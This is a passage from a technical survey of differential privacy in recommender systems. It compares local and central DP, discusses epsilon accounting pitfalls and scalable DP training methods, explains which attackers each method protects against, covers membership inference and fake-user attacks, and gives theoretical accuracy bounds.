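Clipping each example separately gives an interaction-level guarantee. To convert this to a user-level guarantee for someone with 138 interactions, the rule from Ponomareva and colleagues multiplies epsilon by 138 and, at an interaction-level epsilon of 1, multiplies delta by about 10⁶². If delta started at 10⁻⁶, it is now far above 1, so the guarantee provides no protection. Even at an interaction-level epsilon of 0.1, delta would grow by a factor of 136 million and again exceed 1. Only about 110 of these interactions go into training, but at an epsilon of 1 that still leaves delta far above 1.

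In *Private Alternating Least Squares*, Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021) consider user-level privacy critical for recommenders because a user's ratings are correlated and can serve as a fingerprint.

To protect all of a user's interactions directly, the server can sample users instead of interactions. For each sampled user, it adds up the gradients from all their interactions and clips the total to C. It then adds noise to the sum of these clipped totals. Each user can change the sum by at most C, whether they have five ratings or 2,000.

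The stronger, user-level guarantee reduces accuracy considerably. A batch of 256 is 0.04% of the training interactions but 4.2% of the users, so sampling protects each user much less than it protects each interaction. Over the same number of passes, the sampling rate q is about 111 times as high and the number of steps T is about 111 times lower. Epsilon scales roughly with q√T/σ, so it is about ten times as high for the same σ. Clipping also discards most of what very active users could contribute.

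Operators can limit heavy users' influence in other ways. Chien and colleagues use at most a fixed number of randomly chosen ratings from each user. In *Private Learning with Public Features*, Krichene, Mayoraz and colleagues (2024) instead give less weight to examples from users who have many. The same problem arises outside recommenders. In *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xu, Collins and colleagues (2023) limit each user's influence when training image models on centrally stored data.

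### Joint differential privacy

User-level differential privacy conflicts with personalisation if it covers everything the system produces. A user's embedding and recommendations would have to be almost as likely without that user's data as with it, so they could reflect the user's taste only weakly.

Joint differential privacy resolves this by leaving out what each user receives personally. Let A₋ᵤ be everything that the system sends to people other than user u. Chien and colleagues' definition requires, for every user u and every set S of possible outputs,

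> P[A₋ᵤ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A₋ᵤ(D without u) ∈ S] + δ

and the same with the two datasets swapped. Even if all the other users pooled their recommendations, they could learn little about u. The definition sets no limit on what u's own recommendations reveal about u, so those have to stay private.

The usual design adds noise while training the shared item embeddings, then computes each user's embedding from those item embeddings and the user's true history. The second calculation needs no noise because only that user receives the result. Chien and colleagues use this design in private alternating least squares, an alternative to DP-SGD that needs fewer training steps.

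Adding no noise to the user table also helps accuracy. In the calculation above, a user's row would accumulate as much noise as a film's row, 0.56 in one pass. The average user has only about 110 training interactions, so the signal could be at most 0.43. A user embedding computed directly from the true history avoids this noise, and its only errors come from the item embeddings.

### Gaps between stated and actual epsilon

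An accountant's result applies only to the training described in its inputs, which is normally a single run, but researchers often train many models and keep the best. Parsarad and Wagner tried different batch sizes, learning rates, clipping norms and embedding sizes, and chose the settings with the best NDCG on held-out interactions. They also stopped training when the validation results had not improved for six epochs. These choices depend on private data, and the accountant in Opacus does not include them.

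By simple composition, choosing among ten private models with an epsilon of 1 each could bring the total epsilon to as much as 10. The stated epsilon also does not cover the validation interactions, because they influence the choice without any noise. The practical leak may be small, since a choice among 400 possible stopping points can reveal at most 8.6 bits. An operator who wants a valid guarantee still has to tune on public data or include the tuning in the total epsilon.

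The choice of delta can also make a result look better than it is. *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets delta to 1/N for N training examples, whereas Near and Darais recommend a far smaller value.

Batch sampling can cause a larger error. The usual privacy accountants assume Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently. Many systems instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, so each example appears exactly once per pass. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) treats shuffling as the practical case for this reason. Abadi and colleagues shuffled their data but analysed it as independently sampled, and Ghazi and colleagues acknowledge doing the same.

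Shuffling is convenient because hardware runs faster with fixed-size batches, and reading random examples from a large dataset is slow. But it protects privacy less than Poisson sampling does. In the case above with σ = 0.5, Chua and colleagues show that epsilon is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Processing the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection there. With σ = 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

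These are worst-case results for a simplified version of training. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the gap appears in real models by repeatedly training them with and without a target record and measuring how often an attacker can tell the difference. The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on the true epsilon. For an image classifier with a stated epsilon of 1, this bound was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Two careless forms of shuffling produced larger gaps, including a measured epsilon of 1.0 where the stated value was 0.1.

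Annamalai and colleagues note that the gaps often appear only with small batches and strong attackers. Recommenders that train on batches of 256 may well fall in the affected range, though nobody in these studies audited one. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) still found substantial gaps over many passes through the data. They describe a way to do Poisson sampling on large datasets with parallel computing.

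Many large implementations still prefer shuffled batches, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026). Zaki (2025) notes in *Benchmarking Differential Privacy Optimizers* that Opacus uses Poisson sampling by default. A reader relying on a stated epsilon should therefore check how the software formed its batches.

### Faster training for large tables

Adding noise to every row is slow when a catalogue has millions of items. Berlowitz and colleagues trained an industrial model with a vocabulary of 5 million at 232 steps per second without noise and 1.3 with DP-SGD. They give 20 million steps as a typical training run, which would take one day without noise and 178 days with DP-SGD.

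Lim and colleagues' LazyDP postpones the noise for each table row until just before the row is next used, since nothing reads its value in the meantime. If a row goes unused for 1,000 steps, the server can draw one random number per entry instead of 1,000, because the sum of 1,000 independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian, with 1,000 times the variance. The server adds any remaining noise before it releases the model, so the final model has the same distribution as under DP-SGD. Training was 119 times as fast on average. The guarantee covers only the finished model, since anyone watching the table during training could see which rows had changed.

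Ghazi and colleagues reduce the number of rows that need noise. Their simpler method, DP-FEST, selects the most frequent items before training and trains only their rows. The frequencies must come from public data or from a differentially private count, because an exact count would reveal private data.

DP-AdaFEST makes a new selection for every batch. It counts how many examples use each row, after limiting each example's total contribution, and adds noise to the counts. Rows whose noisy count falls below a threshold receive neither a gradient nor noise. The other rows go through the normal DP-SGD update. If σ₁ is the noise multiplier for the counts and σ₂ the one for the gradients, the privacy cost equals that of DP-SGD with

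> σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

With σ₁ = 5 and σ₂ = 1, the combined noise multiplier is 0.98, so the selection adds little privacy loss. On a dataset of about 45 million ad impressions, DP-AdaFEST reduced the number of nonzero gradient entries by a factor of more than 500,000 compared with DP-SGD, while lowering AUC by less than 0.005. AUC measures how well the model separates clicks from non-clicks.

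The selection can improve accuracy because it avoids adding noise to rows with little signal, but it also introduces a bias because items below the threshold receive no update from that batch. MovieLens would be a difficult case because an average film appears only 0.08 times in a batch of 256, so noisy counts with σ₁ = 5 would barely distinguish popular films from unused ones. The method needs larger batches or a catalogue in which a few items account for most of the activity.

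Krichene and colleagues use public item features, such as a film's genre or director. They add noise to a small summary of the private data for each item, then compute the gradient from the noisy summaries and the public features. Features that an item does not have still receive no gradient, so the update stays sparse. One version adds noise to the summaries once and reuses them, so training the item model for more steps does not require more noise.

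Berlowitz and colleagues' method, EANA (embedding-aware noise addition), adds noise only to the embedding rows that the current batch uses. It reached 70 steps per second on the industrial model, but they state that it no longer guarantees differential privacy. Hiding the intermediate models does not fully solve this. Lim and colleagues point out that a row that no example used receives no noise, so anyone who knows its starting value can tell that the item never appeared. If one person then interacts with that item, the row changes and reveals the interaction.

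Berlowitz and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the final model. It applies to a simple linear loss and a single pass over the data, and only if enough examples use each coordinate for the accumulated noise to hide one more use. But each use also adds noise, so the amount of noise partly reveals how often people used the item. With only five uses per coordinate, up to ten non-zero entries per example and a delta of 10⁻⁷, their bound cannot go below an epsilon of about 7.2, however large σ is. The gap between EANA and DP-SGD narrows as the number of uses grows, so EANA is weakest for rare items, where one person's interaction is easiest to identify.

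The case for EANA rests mainly on tests in which researchers planted unusual examples in the training data and checked whether the model had memorised them. On MovieLens 20M with a noise multiplier of 0.01, EANA reduced memorisation substantially, though somewhat less than DP-SGD did. With a multiplier of 0.001, it protected less. These tests measure one kind of leak for the planted examples and don't establish an upper limit on what a different attack could find.

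## Which attackers each method protects against

Differential privacy protects people only against those who see the noisy output, so where a system adds noise determines which attackers it stops. NIST's draft guide (2023), which Near, Darais and their co-authors finalised in March 2025, distinguishes the people the data describes, the curator who collects it, and the consumers who receive the results. Central differential privacy, which includes DP-SGD, relies on the curator to keep the data safe from everyone else, but LDP does not. The table shows which of six possible attackers on a recommender each method protects against.

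| Attacker | With LDP | With DP-SGD | Exposed with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Sees noisy reports | Sees true histories | Whatever the service needs to know, such as which film to stream |
| An employee | Sees noisy reports | Sees true histories, unless access controls allow only the model | The same records |
| A thief of the database | Gets noisy reports | Gets true histories | Names, payments and other records stored without noise |
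| A court | Can obtain noisy reports from the operator | Can obtain any true histories the operator still has | Data on the user's own device |
| Someone with the trained model | Epsilon limits what they learn | Epsilon limits what they learn | Patterns that apply to people in general |
| Another user watching recommendations | Epsilon limits what they learn | Epsilon limits what they learn, if the target's own recommendations stay private | Anything the target posts publicly |

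With DP-SGD, the operator keeps the raw logs. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* points out that central differential privacy offers no protection if someone hacks the server that stores the data. An organisation that publishes its statistics once can then delete the data or move it offline, but a recommender usually has to keep users' histories online for retraining and for personalising each user's results. The safety of these logs therefore depends on encryption and access controls.

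Users also have to trust the operator to run DP-SGD properly, since they cannot check this from their recommendations. But NIST's guide notes that central differential privacy may be better than nothing when people only partly trust whoever holds their data. An honest operator with good security can use it to protect users from everyone outside the company.

LDP protects against the operator only if the operator has no other way to learn the same facts. A streaming service has to know which film to send, and a shop has to know what to ship, so adding noise to a second copy of those records doesn't hide them from the operator. LDP makes more sense for data that the service has no other reason to collect, such as the list of apps on a phone. Even then, users have to trust the software that adds the noise, which usually comes from the operator.

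Users who read that a service "uses differential privacy" cannot tell from that which column of the table applies. *Models Matter*, a study of how to explain the two models to the public, concludes that existing explanations do not give people accurate expectations.

### Linking stored histories to people

Removing names does not make a stolen database of viewing histories anonymous. Netflix published the ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a competition. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov showed how to find a particular subscriber's record in the data. Their algorithm scores every record by how well it matches a few ratings and approximate dates the attacker already knows, giving more weight to obscure films. It accepts the best match only if it is clearly better than the second best.

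"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" showed that eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records in the Netflix Prize dataset, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. The paper also compared the dataset with about 50 public IMDb profiles and found strong matches for two of them. Someone who steals an operator's logs could identify users in the same way, even if the operator trains its model with DP-SGD.

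LDP reports would be harder to match, but a well-informed thief could still do it. This example uses the filtered MovieLens data with an epsilon of 1 per film and assumes, for simplicity, that all films are equally popular and that people choose them independently. If the thief knows eight films that the target watched, the target's report contains at least six of them 63% of the time, but so do about 55 other users' reports. If the thief knows 50 films, the target's report contains at least 30 of them about 98% of the time, and the chance that anyone else's does is only about 3%.

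A thief who finds the right report still learns little about any other single film, because most of the 1s in the report are false. Per-film LDP therefore limits what a thief can learn from a report more than it prevents the thief from finding it.

### Watching recommendations change

Attackers can also learn about purchases without access to the database or the model. In *"You Might Also Like"*, Calandrino and colleagues (2011) did this using public lists of related items, such as those that shops show next to a product. Suppose an attacker knows from public reviews that someone owns ten particular books. If an eleventh book rises on the related-item lists of several of those ten at once, that person may have just bought it. They tested such attacks on several real services. On Hunch, which based recommendations on users' answers to questions, the most cautious version inferred a third of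 the test users' secret answers without error.

Their other attack targets recommenders that rely on users with similar histories. The attacker creates several fake accounts and gives each the items the target is known to have. The system then counts the target among the users most similar to these accounts, and may recommend the target's other items to them. Müllner and colleagues cite later studies that recovered parts of users' histories by observing many recommendations.

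Both LDP and DP-SGD limit these attacks, but under DP-SGD, each retraining adds to the privacy loss. An attacker who compares today's lists with yesterday's is using the output of two training runs. If the operator retrains every day with an epsilon of 1, a purchase that stays in the data for 30 days has a total epsilon of up to 30 by simple composition. Tighter privacy accounting would give a lower total, but the total would still grow with every run. Retraining on stored LDP reports adds no further privacy loss.

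Joint differential privacy does not cover the target's own recommendations, so a family member who shares the account may still learn a lot about the target's history.

### Membership inference against recommenders

*RecPS* (He, Gu and Chen, 2025) introduces RecLiRA, a membership inference attack on single interactions for recommenders that output a probability for each user-item pair. The researchers trained about 500 models, each on a random half of the interactions, and measured each model's confidence about interactions it had not seen. Models tend to be more confident about their own training data, so the attack flags an interaction as likely training data if the model's confidence would be unusually high for one outside the training set.

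The attack was tested on two recommender models, NCF and LightGCN, using MovieLens 1M and two sets of Amazon reviews. LightGCN is a neural network that treats the data as a graph connecting users to items. The attack's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was above 0.9 in every case and about 0.99 on the Amazon data. MINER, the best earlier attack on single interactions, did much worse. In its original evaluation, MINER caught about 15% of the training interactions while wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

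None of these models had any privacy noise. Differential privacy limits the share of training records that an attack can catch (the true positive rate, or TPR) for a given share of other records that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate, or FPR):

> TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With an interaction-level epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the training interactions. At an epsilon of 4, the limit is 5.5%. Above an epsilon of about 6.9, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the attacker at that FPR.

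He et al. use the same relationship to score the risk of each interaction as ln(TPR/FPR), which would estimate epsilon if the attack were perfect. Users' average scores ranged from 4.06 to 4.97. These figures are probably too high, because the method picks the threshold with the highest ratio and does not allow for chance. Each interaction is missing from only about 250 of the models, so the lowest nonzero FPR comes from a single false alarm. For example, catching 144 of 250 members with one false alarm gives a score of 4.97, but a 99% confidence bound on the same counts supports an epsilon of only about 2.8.

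The attack also assumes more access than an ordinary user has. A user normally sees a ranked list, not probabilities, and would need similar data to train the hundreds of models the attack requires. The results are more relevant to an operator assessing its own risk, or to a business partner with direct access to the model's scores.

He et al. suggest deleting risky data instead of adding noise. On the Amazon music data, removing the 5% of users with the highest risk scores lowered the top-100 hit ratio by 37% for NCF and 11% for LightGCN. Removing only the riskiest 70% of those users' interactions brought all of their scores below the original cut-off and lowered the hit ratio by 16% for NCF and 10% for LightGCN.

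### What attacks find after DP-SGD adds noise

DP-SGD can block known attacks even when its epsilon is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) compared it with five defences that have no formal guarantee, using models that classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They chose 500 unusual images that a model would be likely to memorise, such as photographs with the wrong label. For each defence, they trained 64 models and included each image in the training data of a random half of the models. They measured how many of the images a membership inference attack could identify as training data at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

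One version of DP-SGD, with an epsilon above 3,000, classified at least 88% of the normal test photographs correctly. The attack's true positive rate (TPR) was ten times as high against the best of the other defences, which was also slightly less accurate. Another version of DP-SGD had 91% accuracy and an epsilon above 10⁸. Even so, the attack's TPR was at least 5.5 times as high against other defences of similar accuracy. At about 92% accuracy, DP-SGD no longer gave reasonable protection either.

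The gap between the formal bound and these results is plausible because the attacker in these tests saw only the finished model, while the bound also covers an attacker who sees every training step. A better attack might still do more damage, and an epsilon in the thousands would not limit that damage.

Aerni and colleagues focus on unusual images because averages can hide the people most at risk. They trained 20,000 models without any defence and attacked each training image separately. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time, while the usual test across the whole dataset gave a TPR of only 4%. They also point out that a "defence" that reveals whether one chosen person is in the data, but protects everyone else, would pass the usual tests if the dataset were large enough.

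In a recommender, users with rare items or unusual combinations of items are probably the most exposed. The results on photographs may not apply to them, because a rare item's embedding can depend on only a few users. The memorisation tests by Berlowitz and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they used MovieLens and very little noise. Together, the two studies support using DP-SGD with little noise as an extra precaution when a meaningful epsilon would reduce accuracy too much, but they don't justify calling the resulting model private.

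### Audits of LDP

Auditing LDP is easier because the auditor can test the on-device randomiser directly, without training any models. In *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, Arcolezi and Gambs (2023) audited 14 protocols this way, running each one a million times on each of two possible true values. An attack tried to guess the true value from each noisy report, and they counted how often it guessed the first value when that was the true value and when the second was. The logarithm of the ratio of these two rates, with an allowance for chance, gives a lower bound on the actual epsilon.

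At a stated epsilon of 2, the measured epsilon was close to 2 for the simple extension of randomised response and lower for the other protocols. Binary local hashing, the version with two groups, had the lowest, at roughly a quarter of the stated value. For most protocols, the gap between stated and measured epsilon was wider when there were more possible answers.

A low measured value can mean that the protocol reveals less than its epsilon allows, or that the attack is weak. Arcolezi and Gambs don't rule out either explanation. For unary encoding, the attack must be the reason. It picks at random from all the positions that contain a 1, which wastes information when there are many false 1s. An attacker trying to tell whether the user chose film A or film B can look at just those two bits. A report with a 1 for A and a 0 for B is exactly e^ε times as likely if the user chose A as if they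 chose B, so the protocol reveals as much as its epsilon allows. The low audit result therefore doesn't justify a larger epsilon.

The audit also found a bug in a Python package for LDP after measuring a higher epsilon than the package stated. The measured value is a lower bound on the true epsilon with 99% confidence, so this result would be very unlikely if the code were correct.

### Fake users and LDP

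In its threat models, NIST treats the people who supply the data as trusted, because they have no reason to harm their own privacy. But a seller may want to submit false data to raise a product's ranking. Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can buy fake accounts cheaply or take over real ones, and that LDP is very vulnerable to such attacks, especially when epsilon is small.

The vulnerability comes from the server's correction for random flips, which subtracts q for each report and divides by p − q. Each reported 1 therefore adds (1 − q)/(p − q) to the estimate. Honest viewers add 1 on average, because their devices sometimes report a 0. A fake user can skip the random flip and always report a 1, which adds 1.58 at an epsilon of 1.

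A fake user has a larger effect on the counts for pairs of films. To estimate how many people watched both films, the server has to correct for flips in two bits, so the factor for one film is squared. The table shows how many honest viewers one fake user can count for.

| Epsilon per film | Viewers of one film | Viewers of both films in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
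| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

Protecting whole profiles makes the problem worse. If the device divides a total epsilon of 10 by 276, as in the earlier example, one fake user counts as 28 viewers. Sixty fake accounts, about 1% of the users in the MovieLens data, could add nearly 1,700 viewers to a film's count, compared with an average of 256 viewers per film.

The noise also helps fake users hide. Without it, an account that claimed to have watched 940 films would stand out in a dataset where the average is 138. At an epsilon of 1 per film, an average honest report contains about 940 ones, so an attacker can promote 940 films of their choice without sending an unusual number of ones.

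Fake accounts can also distort a model trained with DP-SGD, but the server does not amplify their data. If the server clips each user's total gradient, a fake user can change the sum of gradients in any step by at most the clipping norm C, the same limit as for an honest user. Clipping each interaction separately protects less, because an account with thousands of fake interactions can contribute thousands of clipped gradients.

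One defence against fake LDP reports is to detect and remove them. Zhao and colleagues doubt that this can work well, because even without privacy noise, an attacker can shift data on d items by an amount roughly proportional to √d without being detected. Operators could instead correct final estimates that look abnormal, but attackers can adapt to this.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, the random projection described earlier, reduces each report to a single number. A narrow limit on that number leaves a fake user much less freedom than thousands of bits would. Clipping honest users' data to the same limit would normally bias the results, but the method includes an exact correction for this, so the limit can be tight. If n users have m items each, the authors prove that q fake users can add a total error of at most the order of

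> q√(dm ln n) / (nε)

The corresponding bound for Collision, an earlier method, grows in proportion to m instead of √m. In experiments, the new method's error also grew much more slowly than that of other methods as the number of fake users increased.

This bound covers the total error across all items, so it is most useful against someone trying to ruin the statistics as a whole. A seller, however, usually wants to promote one product. For the MovieLens data with 60 fake users and an epsilon of 1, the formula gives a total error of about 20 in the films' shares of viewers, ignoring constant factors. No film's true share can exceed 1, so a total error of 20 is more than enough to push one film to the top. To stop that kind of attack, the operator may have to make fake accounts harder to create.

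## What theory says each method must cost in accuracy

Many recommenders depend on counts, such as how many people watched a film and how many of them also watched another. Short formulas give the error in these counts under each method. General theorems show how far the same pattern holds for training a whole model.

### How many people watched one film

Suppose each of the 6,038 users in the filtered MovieLens data has one bit for a given film, and the server wants to know how many of the bits are 1. Under randomised response, each report has variance pq whatever the true bit is, so the number of reported 1s has variance npq. Correcting for the flips divides the error by p − q:

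> standard error = √(npq) / (p − q) = √n × e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1)

At an epsilon of 1, this is 77.7 × 0.96, or about 75 viewers.

A trusted operator can count the true bits and add noise once. One bit changes the count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε is enough. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 viewers at ε = 1. Here the same epsilon gives the same protection under both methods, because each limits the effect of changing one bit. The average film has 256 viewers, so the typical error is 29% of the count under LDP and 0.6% when the operator adds the noise.

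The local error grows with the square root of the number of users because every user adds noise, while the central error stays at 1.4. For popular films, more users still reduce LDP's error relative to the viewer count. With 100 times as many users and the same viewing habits, the average film would have 25,600 viewers, and the standard error of that count would be 746, or 2.9%.

Rare films gain less from having more users. Under LDP, a film's count has to be about 149 to be two standard errors above zero among 6,038 users, and about 1,490 among 603,800. The required share of users falls from 2.5% to 0.25%, but a new film needs ten times as many viewers before the server can detect that anyone has watched it. With central noise, three viewers are enough in both cases. The filtered Yelp data are harder still for LDP, since the average business has 25 ratings and the standard error is 95.

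A large catalogue makes false hits likely. If nobody had watched any of the 3,258 films, the highest local estimate would typically be about 265 viewers, more than the average film really has, while the highest central estimate would be about 8.

Protecting whole profiles raises both errors. If devices divide a total epsilon of 10 by 276, as in the earlier example, the standard error per film is about 2,145 viewers. If the operator adds Laplace noise to the true counts for the same total epsilon, the standard error is 39 viewers.

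A better way of scrambling a single bit would not close the gap. In *Distributed Private Data Analysis*, Beimel, Nissim and Omri (2011) prove that when each user sends one message, every LDP method of counting has an error of at least the order of √n/ε. Extra rounds of communication reduce the error only slowly. In *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds*, Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) show that Warner's randomised response is an optimal way to do this kind of counting.

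The lower bound assumes that the server can read every report. Beimel and colleagues also describe a protocol in which users encrypt their noisy values and can decrypt only the total. Its error is on the order of (log n)/ε, but its privacy guarantee depends on attackers not being able to break the encryption. Shuffling reports before the server sees them can also reduce the noise.

### How many people watched both films

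To estimate the overlap between two audiences from flipped profiles, the server corrects each reported bit for the flips, multiplies the two corrected values for each user and adds up the products. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of viewers of the two films, then

> standard error = √(n·v² + (n_A + n_B)·v), where v = e^ε / (e^ε − 1)²

When ε is small, v is close to 1/ε², so the error in a single count, √(n·v), is about √n/ε, and the error in a pair count is about √n/ε². Making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the error by 10 for one film and by 100 for a pair. The table gives standard errors in viewers, for 6,038 users and films of average popularity.

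| Epsilon per film | One film, LDP | One pair, LDP | Either count alone, central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 777 | 7,767 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 154 | 308 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 18 | 6.8 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 0.28 |

The errors for one film and for a pair happen to be equal at an epsilon of 1, but the pair count is much smaller. Two average films would share about 11 viewers by chance. If they shared 60, the excess of 49 would be less than one standard error. For an excess in the same proportion to users to reach three standard errors, the service would need about 126,000 users at an epsilon of 1, and about 1.4 billion at 0.1.

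The central figures in the table are for a single published count. An operator that publishes the counts for all 5.3 million pairs needs more noise, because removing one film from a history of 138 changes 137 of those counts. If the operator keeps at most 138 films per user, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 63 per pair is enough for an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁶. That is not far below the local error, which stays at 75 because the server can estimate every pair from the same flipped profiles without further privacy loss. The gap widens with more users or a smaller epsilon. With 100 times as many users, the local error is about 750 and the central error is still 63. With the original number of users and an epsilon of 0.1, the local error is 7,767 and the central error is about 616.

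The 1/ε² growth comes from flipping the two bits separately. A device could instead answer one question, "did this user watch both films?", and flip that answer, which brings the error back to about 1/ε. But there are 5.3 million pairs and only 6,038 users, so almost no pair would be asked about.

### Lower bounds for learning from local reports

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) shows that, with a reasonable amount of data, LDP can learn exactly what a learner can if it never sees individual examples and only asks for approximate averages over the population, such as the share of people with some property. This equivalence holds up to a polynomial factor in the amount of data.

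Central differential privacy can learn more than local differential privacy (LDP). One example is parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of certain hidden features are present. A central algorithm needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, while a local one needs exponentially many. This is a weak argument against LDP for recommenders, because tastes are unlikely to follow parity rules. LDP can also estimate the gradients used to train a recommender, because they are averages.

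Estimating one average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² users without privacy and 1/(ε²τ²) with LDP. In the construction by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, each further average uses a fresh group of users. In gradient descent, the averages also depend on earlier answers, so a profile uploaded once cannot directly supply them. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues construct a problem that takes exponentially more data when users can reply only once than when they can reply repeatedly, but they do not show that any practical recommendation task behaves this way.

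*Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) expresses the loss of accuracy as a reduction in effective sample size. For small epsilons, n noisy reports give at most as much information as 4ε²n true ones. When each report must protect a whole list of d numbers, the effective sample size for estimating their averages falls to about ε²n/d. With 3,258 films and an epsilon of 1 for the whole profile, the 6,038 reports give about as much information as two true histories, ignoring constants. An epsilon of 1 per film avoids the division by d because it gives much weaker protection.

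A poor choice of noise can increase the error further. Duchi and colleagues show that adding independent Laplace noise to every number in the list gives a squared error proportional to d², compared with d for the best method. Even the best method loses an advantage that non-private statistics has on sparse problems. If only one of the d averages differs from zero, the number of users needed grows with d log d under LDP with one reply per user, compared with log d without privacy.

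*The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines* (Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié, 2012) analyses a further difficulty with recommender data. The server has no record of which items a user has rated, so most of its questions are wasted. In a simple case, each user knows the group of just one of N items, such as whether a film belongs with the comedies or the thrillers. The server could sort the whole catalogue with about N log N users if they could say what they know, but it needs on the order of N² if each can answer only one yes-or-no question. Asking "is your film number 812, and is it a comedy?" gets a yes about once in 2N attempts, and the server needs a yes for every film.

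LDP has a similar effect. Banerjee and colleagues assume that users and items fall into groups, that these groups alone determine the chance of a positive rating, and that each user has rated w randomly chosen items. The server must put every item in the right group, and epsilon covers everything a user reports.

| Situation | Users needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Any number of ratings per user | at least N/ε |
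| Each user has rated a fixed share of the catalogue | about (N log N)/ε is enough |
| Each user has rated a vanishing share | at least N²/w² |
| w far below the cube root of N, and epsilon below 0.69 | at least N²/w |

For the filtered Yelp data, with 7,156 businesses and 18 ratings per user, N²/w² is about 158,000, while the dataset has 9,872 users. For MovieLens, with 3,258 movies and 138 ratings per user, N²/w² is 557, so the general bound of N/ε is more demanding. The stricter N²/w bound does not apply to MovieLens, because 138 is well above the cube root of 3,258, about 15.

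The MaxSense algorithm comes close to the N²/w bound by asking about many items at once. The server sends each user a random set of items, and the device reports, through randomised response, whether the user liked any of them. With 138 ratings per user, a set of about 24 films would contain one rated film on average. The server then groups the items by how often devices reported yes for sets containing them. This works only if the groups' average scores differ enough.

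Most of the extra users are needed to hide which items each user rated. If that list is public and only the ratings are private, the server can query users about items they have rated, and the requirement falls back to about N log N users. But this exposes the list of rated items, which is often more sensitive than the ratings.

Banerjee and colleagues also explain that standard methods for filling in a ratings matrix fail on noisy reports because accurately filling in a user's row from that user's report would breach the user's privacy. Their server therefore learns only the groups of items, and users compute their own recommendations locally.

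### Bounds for central training

For DP-SGD, theorists usually measure excess loss, which is the trained model's loss minus the lowest loss that any allowed parameters could achieve. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) proves that noisy gradient descent has an excess loss per training example of about √d/(εn), where d is now the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. It also proves that no method with the same privacy guarantee can do much better in the worst case.

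Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, extend this to loss on new data. For epsilons up to 1, they show that

> expected excess loss ≤ 10·M·L × max( √(d·ln(1/δ)) / (εn), 1/√n )

L is the maximum norm of one example's gradient, and M is the maximum norm allowed for the parameter vector. The 1/√n term reflects the limited amount of data and is present even without privacy. Once n is large compared with d/ε², privacy no longer changes how fast the loss falls as n grows. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) still describes this rate as optimal.

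The MovieLens example shows how much the privacy unit matters. The training set has about 668,000 interactions, and the model with five numbers per embedding has 46,480 parameters. At an interaction-level epsilon of 1 and a delta of 1/n², the privacy term is 0.0017, close to the data term of 0.0012. For user-level protection, n is only 6,038. Even if training adds noise only to the 16,290 numbers in the film embeddings, the privacy term is 0.088 and the data term is 0.013. The bound on excess loss is then 0.88ML, which is a weak guarantee because no allowed model's excess loss could exceed 2ML.

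These figures are only a guide, because the theorem requires a convex loss and the loss in matrix factorisation is not convex. Reversing the sign of every user and item embedding leaves all the predictions unchanged, so there are at least two best solutions. A convex loss would be just as low halfway between them, where every embedding is zero, but the matrix factorisation loss is higher there.

Chien and colleagues drop convexity and make assumptions about the data instead. They assume that a small number r of hidden factors explains the true ratings matrix exactly, that no user or item dominates those factors, and that each rating is equally likely to be present. Let n be the number of users, m the number of items and f the share of cells filled. Let ζ be the relative error in the completed matrix, meaning the length of the error, taken over all cells, divided by the length of the true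 matrix. Under user-level joint differential privacy, their error bound implies that the following number of users is enough, leaving out constants and logarithms:

> n ≈ m / (ζ·ε·√f)

For MovieLens, with ζ = 0.1 and ε = 1, this gives about 158,000 users. Halving the error doubles the number of users required. Under the best earlier bound, for private Frank-Wolfe, halving the error would multiply that number by 32. Chien and colleagues conjecture that their error has the best possible dependence on the number of items and on εn, but they do not prove it, so fewer users might be enough.

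If each user rates a fixed number of items, doubling the catalogue multiplies this requirement by about 2.8 and the N²/w bound for LDP by 4. The comparison is loose because one result is about predicting ratings and the other is about sorting items into groups.

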